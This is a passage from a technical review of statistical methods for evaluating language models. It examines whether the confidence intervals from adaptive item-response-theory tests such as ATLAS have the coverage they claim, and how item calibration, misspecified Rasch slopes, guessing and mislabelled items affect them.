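The same weakness affects ordinary accuracy scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals for the accuracy of language models on small benchmarks, including the usual normal interval, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy and each benchmark size from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real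 benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

Most of this failure comes from accuracies near 0% or 100%. A direct count for 100 questions gives coverage of 94.3% at a true accuracy of 50%, but only 88% at 95%. An adaptive test largely avoids the problem by keeping each model's accuracy near 50%, but it needs enough suitable items to do this, and a bank that is too easy doesn't have them.

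Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on accuracy. Both performed well at every benchmark size. The Bayesian interval was guaranteed to do so in the main experiment, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution as its prior. Further runs are more informative because the models did much better or worse than the prior assumed. The Bayesian interval's coverage in those runs generally remained at least as good as the normal interval's.

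Their uniform prior is also much weaker than N(0,1). If all items have the same difficulty, it corresponds to a prior on ability with a standard deviation of 1.8 logits and has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to the data. The good results for Bayesian intervals on small benchmarks therefore do not carry over to an adaptive test with a standard normal prior.

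## Do adaptive tests of language models err as little as they report?

Seven recent studies have built adaptive tests for language models. None reports how often its intervals contained a model's ability. Some measured the average error of the ability estimates, which allows a rough check on the standard errors. Others measured only whether the adaptive test ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark.

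### How ATLAS works

The study with the most models is *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, in which Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a test called ATLAS for five benchmarks: WinoGrande and HellaSwag (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC (school science). The answers came from a public leaderboard, and each of the more than 3,000 models had answered every item, so they could compare the short test with the whole bank.

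For each benchmark, Li and colleagues set aside 386 to 521 models, a tenth of the total, for testing and calibrated the items on the rest. They dropped items that more than 95% of models got right, items whose answers hardly varied, and items that correlated less than 0.1 with models' total scores. The number of items left ranged from 627 for TruthfulQA to 5,600 for HellaSwag.

Instead of the Rasch model, ATLAS uses the three-parameter model, with a discrimination a and a floor c for each item:

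p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Fitting this curve to a whole bank at once would take too long, so Li and colleagues fitted groups of at least 100 items separately. They were then able to put the groups on one scale because the same models had answered all of them.

The test starts with an ability estimate of 0 and the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. It then picks each item at random from the five unused items with the most information at the current ability estimate, the posterior mean. It stops when the standard error reaches a target of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

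The standard error here comes from the total information at the estimate, not from the posterior standard deviation. In a long Rasch test the two are almost the same. With a floor c, the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the answers, so an interval taken from the posterior could be wider or narrower than one based on the standard error.

On HellaSwag, ATLAS reached the target standard error of 0.1 after 41 items on average. A Rasch test would need at least 400. A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of information, or about 2.4 per item over 41 items. An item with discrimination a provides at most a²/4 units, so the typical item must have an estimated discrimination of at least 3.1. The short tests are as precise as they appear only if these high estimates are accurate.

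### Reported precision and observed error

Li and colleagues compared each short-test estimate of ability with the estimate from the whole bank. If errors are normal with a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute error should be 0.08. On HellaSwag the average was 0.157, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.197. A nominal 95% interval based on a standard error of 0.1 extends 0.196 on each side, about one standard deviation of the HellaSwag errors, so it would contain the full-bank ability only about 68% of the time.

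The table repeats this calculation for all five benchmarks at the 0.1 target. The coverage figures are inferences from the average errors, not published results. Li and colleagues gave two sets of errors because they estimated full-bank ability both by weighted likelihood, which is maximum likelihood corrected for bias, and by the posterior mean, which the short test also uses.

| Benchmark | Average items | Average error, weighted likelihood | Implied coverage | Average error, posterior mean | Implied coverage |
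| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 68% | 0.087 | 93% |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 69% | 0.136 | 75% |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 70% | 0.138 | 74% |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 94% | 0.089 | 92% |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 99% | 0.072 | 97% |

The HellaSwag result mostly disappears when the full-bank estimate is also a posterior mean. If both comparisons used the same short tests, the two full-bank ability estimates must differ by at least 0.07 on average. This is surprising because, with 100 or more units of information, a standard normal prior should move an estimate of 2 by no more than 0.02, and the bias correction should also be small. Li and colleagues report the difference but do not trace its cause. The 68% may therefore reflect a problem with the full-bank reference rather than with the short test.

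On WinoGrande and GSM8K, the errors are too large with either reference. An average error of 0.136 corresponds to about 34 units of information, but the test reported 100.

The looser targets, 0.2 and 0.3, are less useful for this comparison because most tests stopped at or near the 30-item minimum, when their standard error was probably already well below the target.

### Why the coverage figures are rough

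The reference estimate comes from the full bank, which includes the short test's items, and this overlap makes the short test's errors look smaller than they are. Under the response model, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is roughly the short test's variance minus the full bank's. If the standard error is 0.1 for the short test and 0.05 for the full bank, the difference should have a standard deviation of 0.087. Both estimates also rely on the same estimated item properties, so a mistake in those can affect both and go unnoticed.

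Li and colleagues also ran ATLAS on the separate subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. In college chemistry, the bank was so small that every model answered all 77 items before the test ended, and the average error was 0.029. Since the test used the whole bank, this number measures only the difference between two ways of estimating ability from the same answers. With a target standard error of 0.3, tests on most subjects were much shorter than the bank, and average errors ranged from 0.06 to 0.24. Normal errors with a standard error of 0.3 would average 0.24 in absolute value, so the errors on these subjects were no larger than reported.

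The coverage estimates also depend on the assumption that errors are normal. Li and colleagues give a standard error for each average error, so we can calculate how much the errors vary between models. On WinoGrande, the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 0.27, but normal errors with the same average would have a standard deviation of 0.12. A minority of models must have very large errors, so coverage for the rest is probably better than the table suggests. If the absolute errors followed a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail, coverage based on the weighted-likelihood reference would be 79% for WinoGrande and 76% for HellaSwag.

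The same numbers give the root-mean-square error, which doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It is about 0.31 on WinoGrande and 0.25 on HellaSwag. With the posterior mean as reference, it is between 0.13 and 0.29 on all five benchmarks, above the target of 0.1.

Some of the large errors may come from tests that stopped at the 500-item limit. Such a test can report a standard error above 0.1, and its interval is then wider than the table assumes. On WinoGrande, tests averaged 70 items and none was shorter than 30, so at most 8.5% reached the limit. Those tests would have to miss by at least 0.7 on average to account for the whole excess. That is conceivable for models close to random guessing, about which even 500 items may reveal little. On HellaSwag, at most 2.4% of tests can have reached the limit, too few to explain much.

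The choice of response curve also changes the precision that ATLAS reports for a given number of items. Without the floor c, the test needed 198 items on WinoGrande before its reported standard error reached the 0.1 target, nearly three times as many as with it. The average error fell only from 0.155 to 0.121, which still implies coverage of about 80%.

Li and colleagues found little dependence between items overall. These errors are all for models similar to the ones used for calibration, and errors were larger for later models. Publishing each model's estimate, standard error and full-bank ability would let anyone count the intervals that don't contain the full-bank ability.

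ATLAS also predicts the full-bank score, but without any interval. The prediction combines the observed answers to the items it gave with the response model's probabilities for the others. At the 0.1 target, the average error was between 2 and 5 percentage points. For GSM8K it was 3.9 points after 70 adaptive items, compared with 2.6 points after 100 random ones.

### A medical test with surprisingly small errors

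*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists ability estimates from the full question bank and from the adaptive test for each of its 38 models, so readers can check each model's interval. The bank has 2,815 unpublished multiple-choice questions from a Chinese examination for medical students, calibrated on the responses of more than 40,000 students. The response model gives each question its own discrimination but has no floor for guessing. The adaptive test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3, after 37 questions on average.

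The study measured average error and rank agreement, not coverage. In its table, all 38 intervals contain the full-bank ability. If the 95% intervals were correct and their errors independent, all 38 would contain it 14% of the time, so this result is unremarkable by itself.

The small size of the errors is harder to explain. The intervals extend about 0.59 on each side of the estimate, but no estimate is off by more than 0.27. The root-mean-square error is 0.150, half the stated standard error. If the errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation near 0.3, the chance of all 38 being this small would be less than one in a million.

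The adaptive test's ranking also agrees with the full bank's more closely than we would expect if the errors were independent. The two orders are the same apart from ties, although many neighbouring models have almost equal abilities. The top two, for example, have full-bank abilities of 2.25 and 2.24. With independent errors of 0.15, the test would reverse that pair 48% of the time.

The abilities also don't fit the answers very well. On the adaptive test, o1-mini got 88% of its items right and has an estimated ability of 1.43, while minimax-m1 got 75% right and has an estimate of 1.83. The items in this bank have similar discriminations, and their difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.20. Two strong models would both get items from the hard end of this narrow range, so the one with many more right answers should normally have the higher estimate. The pattern would make sense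 if the adaptive abilities in the table had been sorted by size and no longer matched the models beside them. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but until someone checks the original records, the 38 successes are weak evidence that the intervals work.

The paper's simulation is more informative. It used 3,600 simulated test-takers whose answers followed the response model exactly, with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5. When the test stopped at a standard error of 0.5, the root-mean-square error was 0.72. The prior explains most of the gap between these two figures. If the standard error is the posterior standard deviation, then at 0.5 the N(0,1) prior pulls estimates a quarter of the way to zero, and the normal approximation used earlier for 30-item tests predicts a root-mean-square error of 0.68. At an ability of 3, the same approximation gives coverage of about 70%.

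### Reliability calculated from the reported errors

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets. They kept it because adding discriminations and floors did not improve its predictions of held-out answers.

For the adaptive test, however, they used 200 simulated test-takers with abilities drawn from N(0,1). Their measure of quality was empirical reliability,

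R = 1 − (average of 1/I) / (variance of the ability estimates),

where I is each test-taker's total information. To reach a reliability of 95%, adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer.

Reliability cannot show whether the standard errors are right, because it is calculated from them. If a response model overstates the information by a factor of two, the average of 1/I is half what it should be, so R goes up and the test looks more reliable than it would with correct standard errors.

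A result on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, shows why an independent check is needed. Truong and colleagues report 95% reliability after 31 adaptive questions. But 31 Rasch items give at most 7.75 units of information, so the error variance 1/I is at least 0.129. With an ability variance of 1, reliability is then at most about 0.89, and reaching 0.95 takes at least 76 perfectly matched items. With 31 items, the reliability formula gives 0.95 only if the estimates have a variance of 2.6 or more, far above that of the simulated abilities. Either the estimates had much larger errors than the information implied, or the simulation differed from its description.

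Truong and colleagues also analyzed real answers, but not with an adaptive test. For each dataset they took one model, drew 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions, and estimated the model's ability from each set. They called the method reliable if the distribution of estimates included the ability estimated from the full dataset. The results show that differences in difficulty between sets of questions distort Rasch estimates less than raw averages. But this standard for reliability is easy to meet, because widely scattered estimates are more likely to include the right value, and it does not involve the width of any interval.

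### Confidence in the order of two models

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* comes closest to testing a stated probability. It covers tasks such as summarization and translation, where each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of being marked right or wrong. In its model, the expected score p follows the Rasch curve, and actual scores are normally distributed around p with variance k × p(1 − p). The evaluator estimates k from earlier data.

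The method gives items to several models at once and calculates the probability that one is better than another from the difference between their estimates and the two standard errors. It declares an order at 95% confidence, or a tie if the budget runs out first. The study used 21 models and nine combinations of dataset and metric, repeatedly holding out four models and ranking them with a budget equivalent to about 20 items per model.

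The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with those from the full data, compared with 0.62 for random items at the same cost. Kendall's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. When the method ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time. It declared a tie for 51% of pairs, while bootstrap intervals from the full data left 26% tied.

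Accuracy of 99% at 95% confidence is compatible with correct standard errors, because the 95% is a minimum and many pairs are so far apart that the stated confidence is close to 100%. Near-ties matter most for calibration. Of the pairs that were tied on the full data, the method wrongly called about 6% different on average, close to the nominal 5%. On GovReport, a summarization dataset, it wrongly called 24% different, but only three pairs there were tied.

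This is encouraging, especially because the method checks its confidence repeatedly and stops giving items for pairs that look settled, a practice that tends to produce false differences. Two features counteract this: the method ignores part of the information in each score, so its standard errors tend to be too large, and its prior has a variance of 25, so it barely pulls the estimates. But correct ordering doesn't establish coverage, because if every model's estimate were half a logit too high, every ability interval could be wrong even though all the comparisons were right.

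### Stable curves and matching rankings

The remaining studies contain even less information about intervals. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used an adaptive test to follow models through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from text. They calibrated the items on 102 models, estimating a discrimination for each one, and treated the estimates as known. The test always chose the most informative item, stopped after a fixed number of items, between 10 and 500, and reported the peak of the posterior.

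The evaluation of the adaptive test covered 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six models. Validity was measured by the average distance between the ability rank on one benchmark and the accuracy rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Noise was measured by the estimate's total movement between successive versions, divided by its overall change during training. With 50 items per benchmark, the adaptive test had an average rank distance of 8.8 and a noise measure of 6.5, compared with 15.2 and 19.1 for a fixed subset of the same size.

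A smoother training curve helps a developer, but it can hide errors. Two neighbouring versions of a model have similar abilities, so the test often gives them the same items. If those items happen to suit the model, both estimates are too high by about the same amount and the curve stays smooth. Hofmann and colleagues did not compare the curve's movements or the errors in the estimates with the standard errors.

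*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to six safety benchmarks, where a "right" answer is a safe one. The study measured only rank agreement, using ten held-out models at a time. On AIR-Bench, six of the 5,694 items were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full safety score. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, randomly chosen items did as well as adaptively chosen ones.

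Large errors can still give a high rank correlation if the models differ widely in ability. If abilities and errors are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that the standard deviation of the errors is almost half that of the abilities. The correlation would be the same whether the reported error was correct or five times too small.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured average error in predicting the full-benchmark score, not in estimating ability. They tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, calibrated on three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. On three benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items gave errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight.

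If the response model were exactly right, adaptive selection should not lose its advantage so quickly. This may be partly because it uses up the steepest items first, which is how Spagliardi and colleagues explain a similar convergence in their rankings. But that does not explain why random items sometimes do better. A random subset represents the whole benchmark, whereas the most informative items may share some peculiarity that the single ability number does not capture. Adding more of these items would then reduce the reported standard error without bringing the predicted score closer to the real one.

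SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, is the clearest case. With over 3,000 of its 11,435 items, adaptive selection reached a rank correlation of only 0.82, while random selection reached 0.97. A test that long would normally report a very small standard error. Random items did just as well when Spagliardi and colleagues scored them with the same estimated difficulties and discriminations, so the problem comes from using those estimates to choose items. They had only 29 models for this benchmark and held out ten, so they had to calibrate more than 11,000 items on 19 models.

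## What if item difficulties are estimated from few models, or the Rasch curve is wrong?

A calibration on few models, such as the 19 used for SafetyBench, leaves every item's difficulty uncertain, but an adaptive test treats the estimates as exact. In a Rasch test, errors that are independent across items nearly cancel, but errors shared by many items do not, however long the test is. The percentages and worked examples below are direct calculations unless a study is named.

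### What the interval leaves out

Jewsbury and Nydick (2026), in *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration*, split the posterior variance of ability into two parts. The first is the variance with the item properties held fixed, averaged over the values that the calibration data leave plausible. It shrinks as the test gets longer. The second is how much the posterior mean varies across those values, which shrinks as the calibration sample grows. A joint posterior over ability and item properties includes both parts, but an evaluator who fixes the difficulties at their estimates leaves out the second.

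The standard error of a difficulty, like that of an ability, depends on the total information in the answers. If the calibrating models have known abilities that follow a standard normal distribution, each model provides average information of 0.207 about an item of difficulty 0 and 0.116 about an item of difficulty 2.

| Calibrating models | Standard error, difficulty 0 | Standard error, difficulty 2 |
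| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

A model's estimated ability depends on the average of the difficulty errors over the items it answers, so even the large errors in the upper rows mostly cancel if they are independent. With 25 calibrating models and 100 items, errors of 0.44 average out to about 0.04, which is small next to the test's standard error of 0.20. Uncertain difficulties also make the response curve slightly flatter than the Rasch model assumes. Together, the two effects lower the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94% with 25 calibrating models, and to between 92% and 93% with 12.

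A calculation on real answers gives a larger effect. Takayama and Shimizu estimated abilities on MMLU's 57 subjects for 22 models that appear on two leaderboards. The pooled standard error was 0.175 with the item properties fixed and 0.239 with their estimation error included. If the larger figure is right, a nominal 95% interval based on the smaller one covers the true ability about 85% of the time. In business ethics, the standard errors are 0.264 and 0.481, and the coverage would be 72%. A shortage of models is unlikely to explain the gap, since the calibration used more than 6,500 leaderboard entries.

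### Choosing the luckiest items

An adaptive test selects the items in its bank that appear most informative. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, explain that selecting a best subset in this way tends to favor items whose estimation errors make them look better than they are. If 100 items of suitable difficulty all have a true discrimination of 1, and the calibration errors in discrimination have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ten items with the highest estimates will have an average estimated discrimination of about 1.43. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so the calculated information from these items is about twice the true amount.

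The same two psychometricians studied this effect in 2000, using a bank of 100 English items from Dutch schools. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) summarize the results in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*. Both maximum-information and Bayesian selection rules selected items calibrated on smaller samples more often at every ability level, and almost never selected items with below-average discrimination.

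Olea and colleagues then simulated tests under the three-parameter model to measure how much the reported precision was overstated, using banks of 197 and 788 items modeled on a real English grammar test. With 500 calibrating test-takers, the adaptive test's reported information was about 30% too high for abilities between −1 and 2, and nearly 40% too high at worst. With 1,000, it was still 12% to 24% too high. The overstatement was much smaller when items were selected at random. If the actual errors were as large as the true information implies, nominal 95% intervals would contain the true ability about 91% of the time when information was overstated by 30%, and 90% of the time when it was overstated by 40%.

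The problem hardly showed in the errors of the ability estimates, because a test that picks overrated items still picks reasonably good ones. A study that measures only average error would therefore miss it.

The problem also grew with the ratio of bank size to test length. That ratio was at most 39 to 1 in these simulations, but about 137 to 1 for ATLAS, which used about 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. Calibrating on more than 3,000 models would have reduced the errors in ATLAS's discrimination estimates, but ATLAS also chose from far more items, which made it more likely to pick ones whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

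A Rasch test avoids most of this because it does not estimate discriminations. Olea and colleagues tried the Rasch rule of choosing items by difficulty alone on their three-parameter bank. It almost eliminated the overstatement, since it selected about as many items with underestimated discriminations as with overestimated ones. It also made the ability estimates less accurate, because it did not favor the steepest items. That loss does not arise in a bank that follows the Rasch model, where all items are equally steep.

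Difficulty estimates can still mislead at the edges of a Rasch bank. Items that appear very hard are mostly easier than estimated, whereas errors near the middle go in either direction. Suppose true difficulties follow a standard normal distribution and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Items with an estimated difficulty of 2 then have an average true difficulty of only 1.83, because the bank has more items slightly easier than 2 that could be overestimated than harder ones that could be underestimated. A model of ability 1.83 solves half of these items and receives an ability estimate of 2, even in a very long test. Bayesian difficulty estimates with a suitable prior correct for this by shrinking toward the average difficulty.

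### When the items share an error

If every difficulty in the bank is 0.2 logits too high, every ability estimate is also 0.2 logits too high. This error moves the zero of the scale, so it matters only when the evaluator compares the estimate with a capability threshold set on another scale.

Even without an outside threshold, the items given to a strong model can share an error that the rest of the bank doesn't have. Suppose the calibrating models vary in how well they do on hard items relative to what a single ability number predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits. With 12 such models, the estimated difficulties of the hard items as a group will typically be off by 0.7/√12 ≈ 0.2 logits relative to the easy ones. Adding more hard items to the bank doesn't reduce this error, because the same 12 models calibrate them all.

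For a test that uses only these hard items, the variance of the ability estimate is then 4/n + 0.2², but the test reports 4/n:

| Items | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | Coverage of a 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 83% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 45% |

The actual standard error never falls below 0.2, so coverage gets worse as the test gets longer. These percentages are averages over many hypothetical calibrations. An evaluator has only one item bank, and its error is the same for every strong model, so the intervals that miss the true ability will mostly miss on the same side.

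Changing how evaluators collect answers can also produce a shared error. Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards, one of which stored the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, while the other had the model generate an answer and marked it right or wrong. The same models tended to get higher ability estimates from the marked answers. If an item bank were calibrated on one kind of record and used with the other, this difference would shift its credible intervals.

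### How many models are enough?

Takayama and Shimizu simulated the calibration of 100 items on 25 to 1,000 models. With 100 or more models, the uncertainty in the item properties fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. The models' recorded probabilities were more useful than right-or-wrong answers. When 100 models already had right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers.

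Querying the same few models many times makes estimates of item difficulty more precise, but only up to a limit, which can be calculated roughly. Suppose each model has its own strengths and weaknesses, so that its log-odds of solving an item differ from the Rasch prediction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that this amount is the same in every query. A model's single answer to an item that it has about an even chance of solving adds sampling variance of about 4 to this variance of 1. Twelve models queried once each therefore give a standard error of √(5/12) = 0.65 for the item's difficulty. Unlimited queries to the same twelve models would reduce it only to √(1/12) = 0.29, which sixty different models would achieve with one answer each.

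Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. They studied the distribution of item difficulties in 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for all but the agent benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model with an added guessing term for multiple-choice questions. On the three sets of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, each model answered every problem 32 times. The fit treats the resulting 384 answers per problem as independent given the abilities and difficulties, so its stated uncertainty leaves out the models' individual strengths and weaknesses on particular problems.

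Sun and colleagues checked stability by re-estimating the difficulties with one model removed at a time. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each new fit uses 11 of the 12 models in the original fit. If all items were equally difficult and the estimates differed only by chance, the correlation would still be about √(11/12) = 0.96. Comparing fits from two separate sets of models would be a much harder test.

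In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulties of all 14,042 MMLU items from 1,000 open models, and again from each of two random halves of 500. The estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.992. Since the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24, this implies a random error of about 0.2 in each half's estimates, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

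But the 1,000 models include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Paquin and Jain call this redundancy harmless for item properties. That is reasonable if errors are independent between models, but a random split puts closely related models in both halves. If all models derived from the same base model share a weakness on certain items, those items seem harder than they are in both halves, and the correlation between the halves stays high. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.7 logits, the shared error would be 0.02 with 869 unrelated models but 0.10 if only the 50 combinations count as separate. Splitting the models by family would show which figure is more accurate.

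The distribution of the models' abilities matters as well as the number of models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks, using three response models and four estimation methods. Classical methods could become infeasible for large benchmarks. Methods that remained feasible sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

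Non-normal abilities can cause errors in the estimated difficulties. Suppose 5% of the calibrating models solve an item. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the item's difficulty is about 3.4. If instead a tenth of the models have ability 3 and the rest have ability −⅓, the mean and standard deviation are still 0 and 1, but the difficulty is about 3.7. In the second case, a calibration that assumes normality and uses only the share of models that solve each item will place this item 0.3 logits too low. It will make similar errors on other items of about the same difficulty, so the errors will not average out for a model at the top of the scale.

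### When the items are flatter or steeper than assumed

Suppose the difficulties are exactly right but the Rasch curve is wrong because every item the test selects has discrimination a, while the fit assumes 1. The following derivation does not come from a published paper. It uses standard results on stochastic approximation, a method that Robbins and Monro introduced in 1951 for finding the root of a function from noisy measurements.

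After n items the total information, as the Rasch model calculates it, is about n/4. The next item has a difficulty equal to the current estimate θ̂, so the fit expects a right answer half the time. If X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new estimate is approximately

θ̂ + (4/n)(X − ½).

The true chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − θ̂))), which is about ½ + a(θ − θ̂)/4 when the estimate is close. On average, then, each item removes a fraction a/n of the error, while the randomness of the answer adds a variance of (4/n)² × ¼ = 4/n². If V is the variance of the estimate after n items, after the next one it is about

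V × (1 − 2a/n) + 4/n².

Setting V = C/n and matching the terms in 1/n² gives C(2a − 1) = 4. For a above ½, the variance in a long test is therefore

4/(n(2a − 1)),

while the posterior reports 4/n. The two agree only when a is 1.

| True discrimination | Actual variance | Reported variance | Coverage of a 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 20/n | 4/n | 62% |
| 0.7 | 10/n | 4/n | 78% |
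| 0.8 | 6.7/n | 4/n | 87% |
| 1.0 | 4/n | 4/n | 95% |
| 1.2 | 2.9/n | 4/n | 98% |
| 1.5 | 2/n | 4/n | 99% |

If a is below ½, early errors shrink more slowly than the interval, and coverage eventually falls to zero. The prior delays this effect in tests of ordinary length. The same calculation at a = 0.7 with an N(0,1) prior gives average coverage, for models drawn from that prior, of about 85% after 30 items and 82% after 100.

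The reason is that the score is no longer a martingale. When the ability estimate is too high, the test gives items that are too hard. If the items are flat, the AI model solves more of them than the Rasch model predicts for its true ability. The extra right answers count as evidence of high ability, so the error partly sustains itself. If the items are steep, the AI model solves fewer than predicted, and the estimate returns to the truth faster than the posterior implies.

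The overrated items in the earlier example have the same problem. Their true discrimination is 1 but the test uses 1.43, so the ratio is 0.7 and coverage falls toward 78%. The actual standard error is only 11% larger than with correct discriminations, which fits the finding that the problem affects reported precision much more than the ability estimates.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that, under suitable conditions, the posterior from a wrong model still approaches a normal distribution, but its credible sets are not valid confidence sets. A normal-looking posterior is therefore no evidence that the Rasch curve is right. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) adds that the credible sets can be too small or too large, depending on the true distribution. In the adaptive Rasch test, they are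 too small when a is below 1 and too large when a is above 1.

Adaptive selection changes the error that a wrong slope causes. In a fixed test with every item at difficulty 0 and slope a = 0.7, a model of ability 2 would solve 80% of items, and the Rasch estimate would settle at 1.4. An adaptive test with correct difficulties converges on the difficulty at which the model solves half the items, which equals its true ability whatever the slope. The estimate is therefore centred correctly, but the interval around it has the wrong width.

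### Which slopes matter

It does no harm if every item in the bank has the same slope, even if that slope isn't 1. If every item has discrimination 0.7, a Rasch calibration multiplies all abilities and difficulties by 0.7, and the curve in the new units has slope 1. The validity of the intervals depends instead on the discrimination of the selected items relative to the slope that sets the scale. In a long test, differences in slope among the selected items also do little harm if the slopes average 1 and are unrelated to the order in which the test uses the items, because the average slope determines how quickly errors disappear.

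The intervals can have the wrong width when slope is related to difficulty, because strong and weak models then get items with different slopes. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found this pattern in the answers of 29 models to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty, 1.65, and the lowest median discrimination, 0.77. Computer science and AI questions had a median difficulty of about 0.10 and a median discrimination of 2.63. With only 29 models, the estimates for single questions are rough. Still, if a Rasch scale took its unit from questions with a discrimination of 1.1, the engineering questions would have a relative slope of 0.7, and a strong model that received mostly these questions would get an interval that is too narrow.

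MMLU items also differ in slope. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a slope of zero for 3,697 of the 14,042 items, meaning that success on them did not rise with ability. Average slopes ranged from 0.16 in high school mathematics to 1.93 in high school government and politics. (In the logit units used here, both figures would be 1.7 times as large.) Each subject has its own ability scale, so a Rasch test of one subject could account for that subject's average slope by rescaling ability, but a test that mixes subjects could not.

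The derivation also understates the error from using the Rasch model, because it assumes that the difficulties are correct. An evaluator who uses the wrong curve in the test has probably used it in the calibration as well. Suppose an item has difficulty 2 and discrimination 0.7, in a bank where most items have discrimination 1. About 22% of models with standard normal abilities solve it, and a Rasch calibration that matches this share gives it a difficulty of 1.5. If all the hard items are like this one, a model of ability 2 solves half of them and gets an estimate near 1.5. After 100 items the interval extends only 0.39 on each side, so it usually excludes the true ability.

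### Guessing and faulty items

An adaptive Rasch test selects items near the model's estimated ability, where guessing flattens the curve. With a guessing floor of 25%, a model solves half of the items whose difficulty is 0.69 logits above its ability. If the difficulties come from a calibration that allowed for guessing, the Rasch estimate is therefore 0.69 logits too high for every model.

This shift is the same at all abilities, so it could pass as a change in the scale's zero point. But the curve is also only two thirds as steep as the Rasch curve at the 50% point. Putting a = ⅔ into the formula gives coverage of 74%, even for an interval for the shifted value. A calibration that ignores guessing absorbs part of this flattening into the scale. If the scale took its unit from a typical slope of 0.8, coverage would be about 89%.

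Faulty items have the opposite effect, because they limit how often strong models can succeed. Paquin and Jain cite an earlier finding that 6.49% of MMLU's labels are wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) counts 88 invalid questions among 997 in GSM8K, based on an earlier human review. It reports that correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second place.

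Better models may do worse on items with a wrong answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 of about 19,000 items as possible errors. A strong language model, which weighed the judgments of several others, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or without a single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Land and Bikel point out that when response curves have no ceiling, such errors distort the estimates of discrimination or difficulty. The Rasch model's only item parameter is difficulty, so a wrongly keyed item looks hard.

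An adaptive test will then give the faulty items mainly to the strongest models. Suppose 5% of the items in a bank are faulty and all of them are among the fifth that look hardest, so that a quarter of the hard items are faulty. Suppose also that strong models never match the wrong keys and that the difficulties of the sound items are correct. A strong model then solves half of the hard items when its ability is 0.69 logits above their difficulty, so the Rasch estimate is 0.69 logits too low. A longer test of the same kind narrows the interval around this wrong value.

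## Are benchmark items independent once ability is given?

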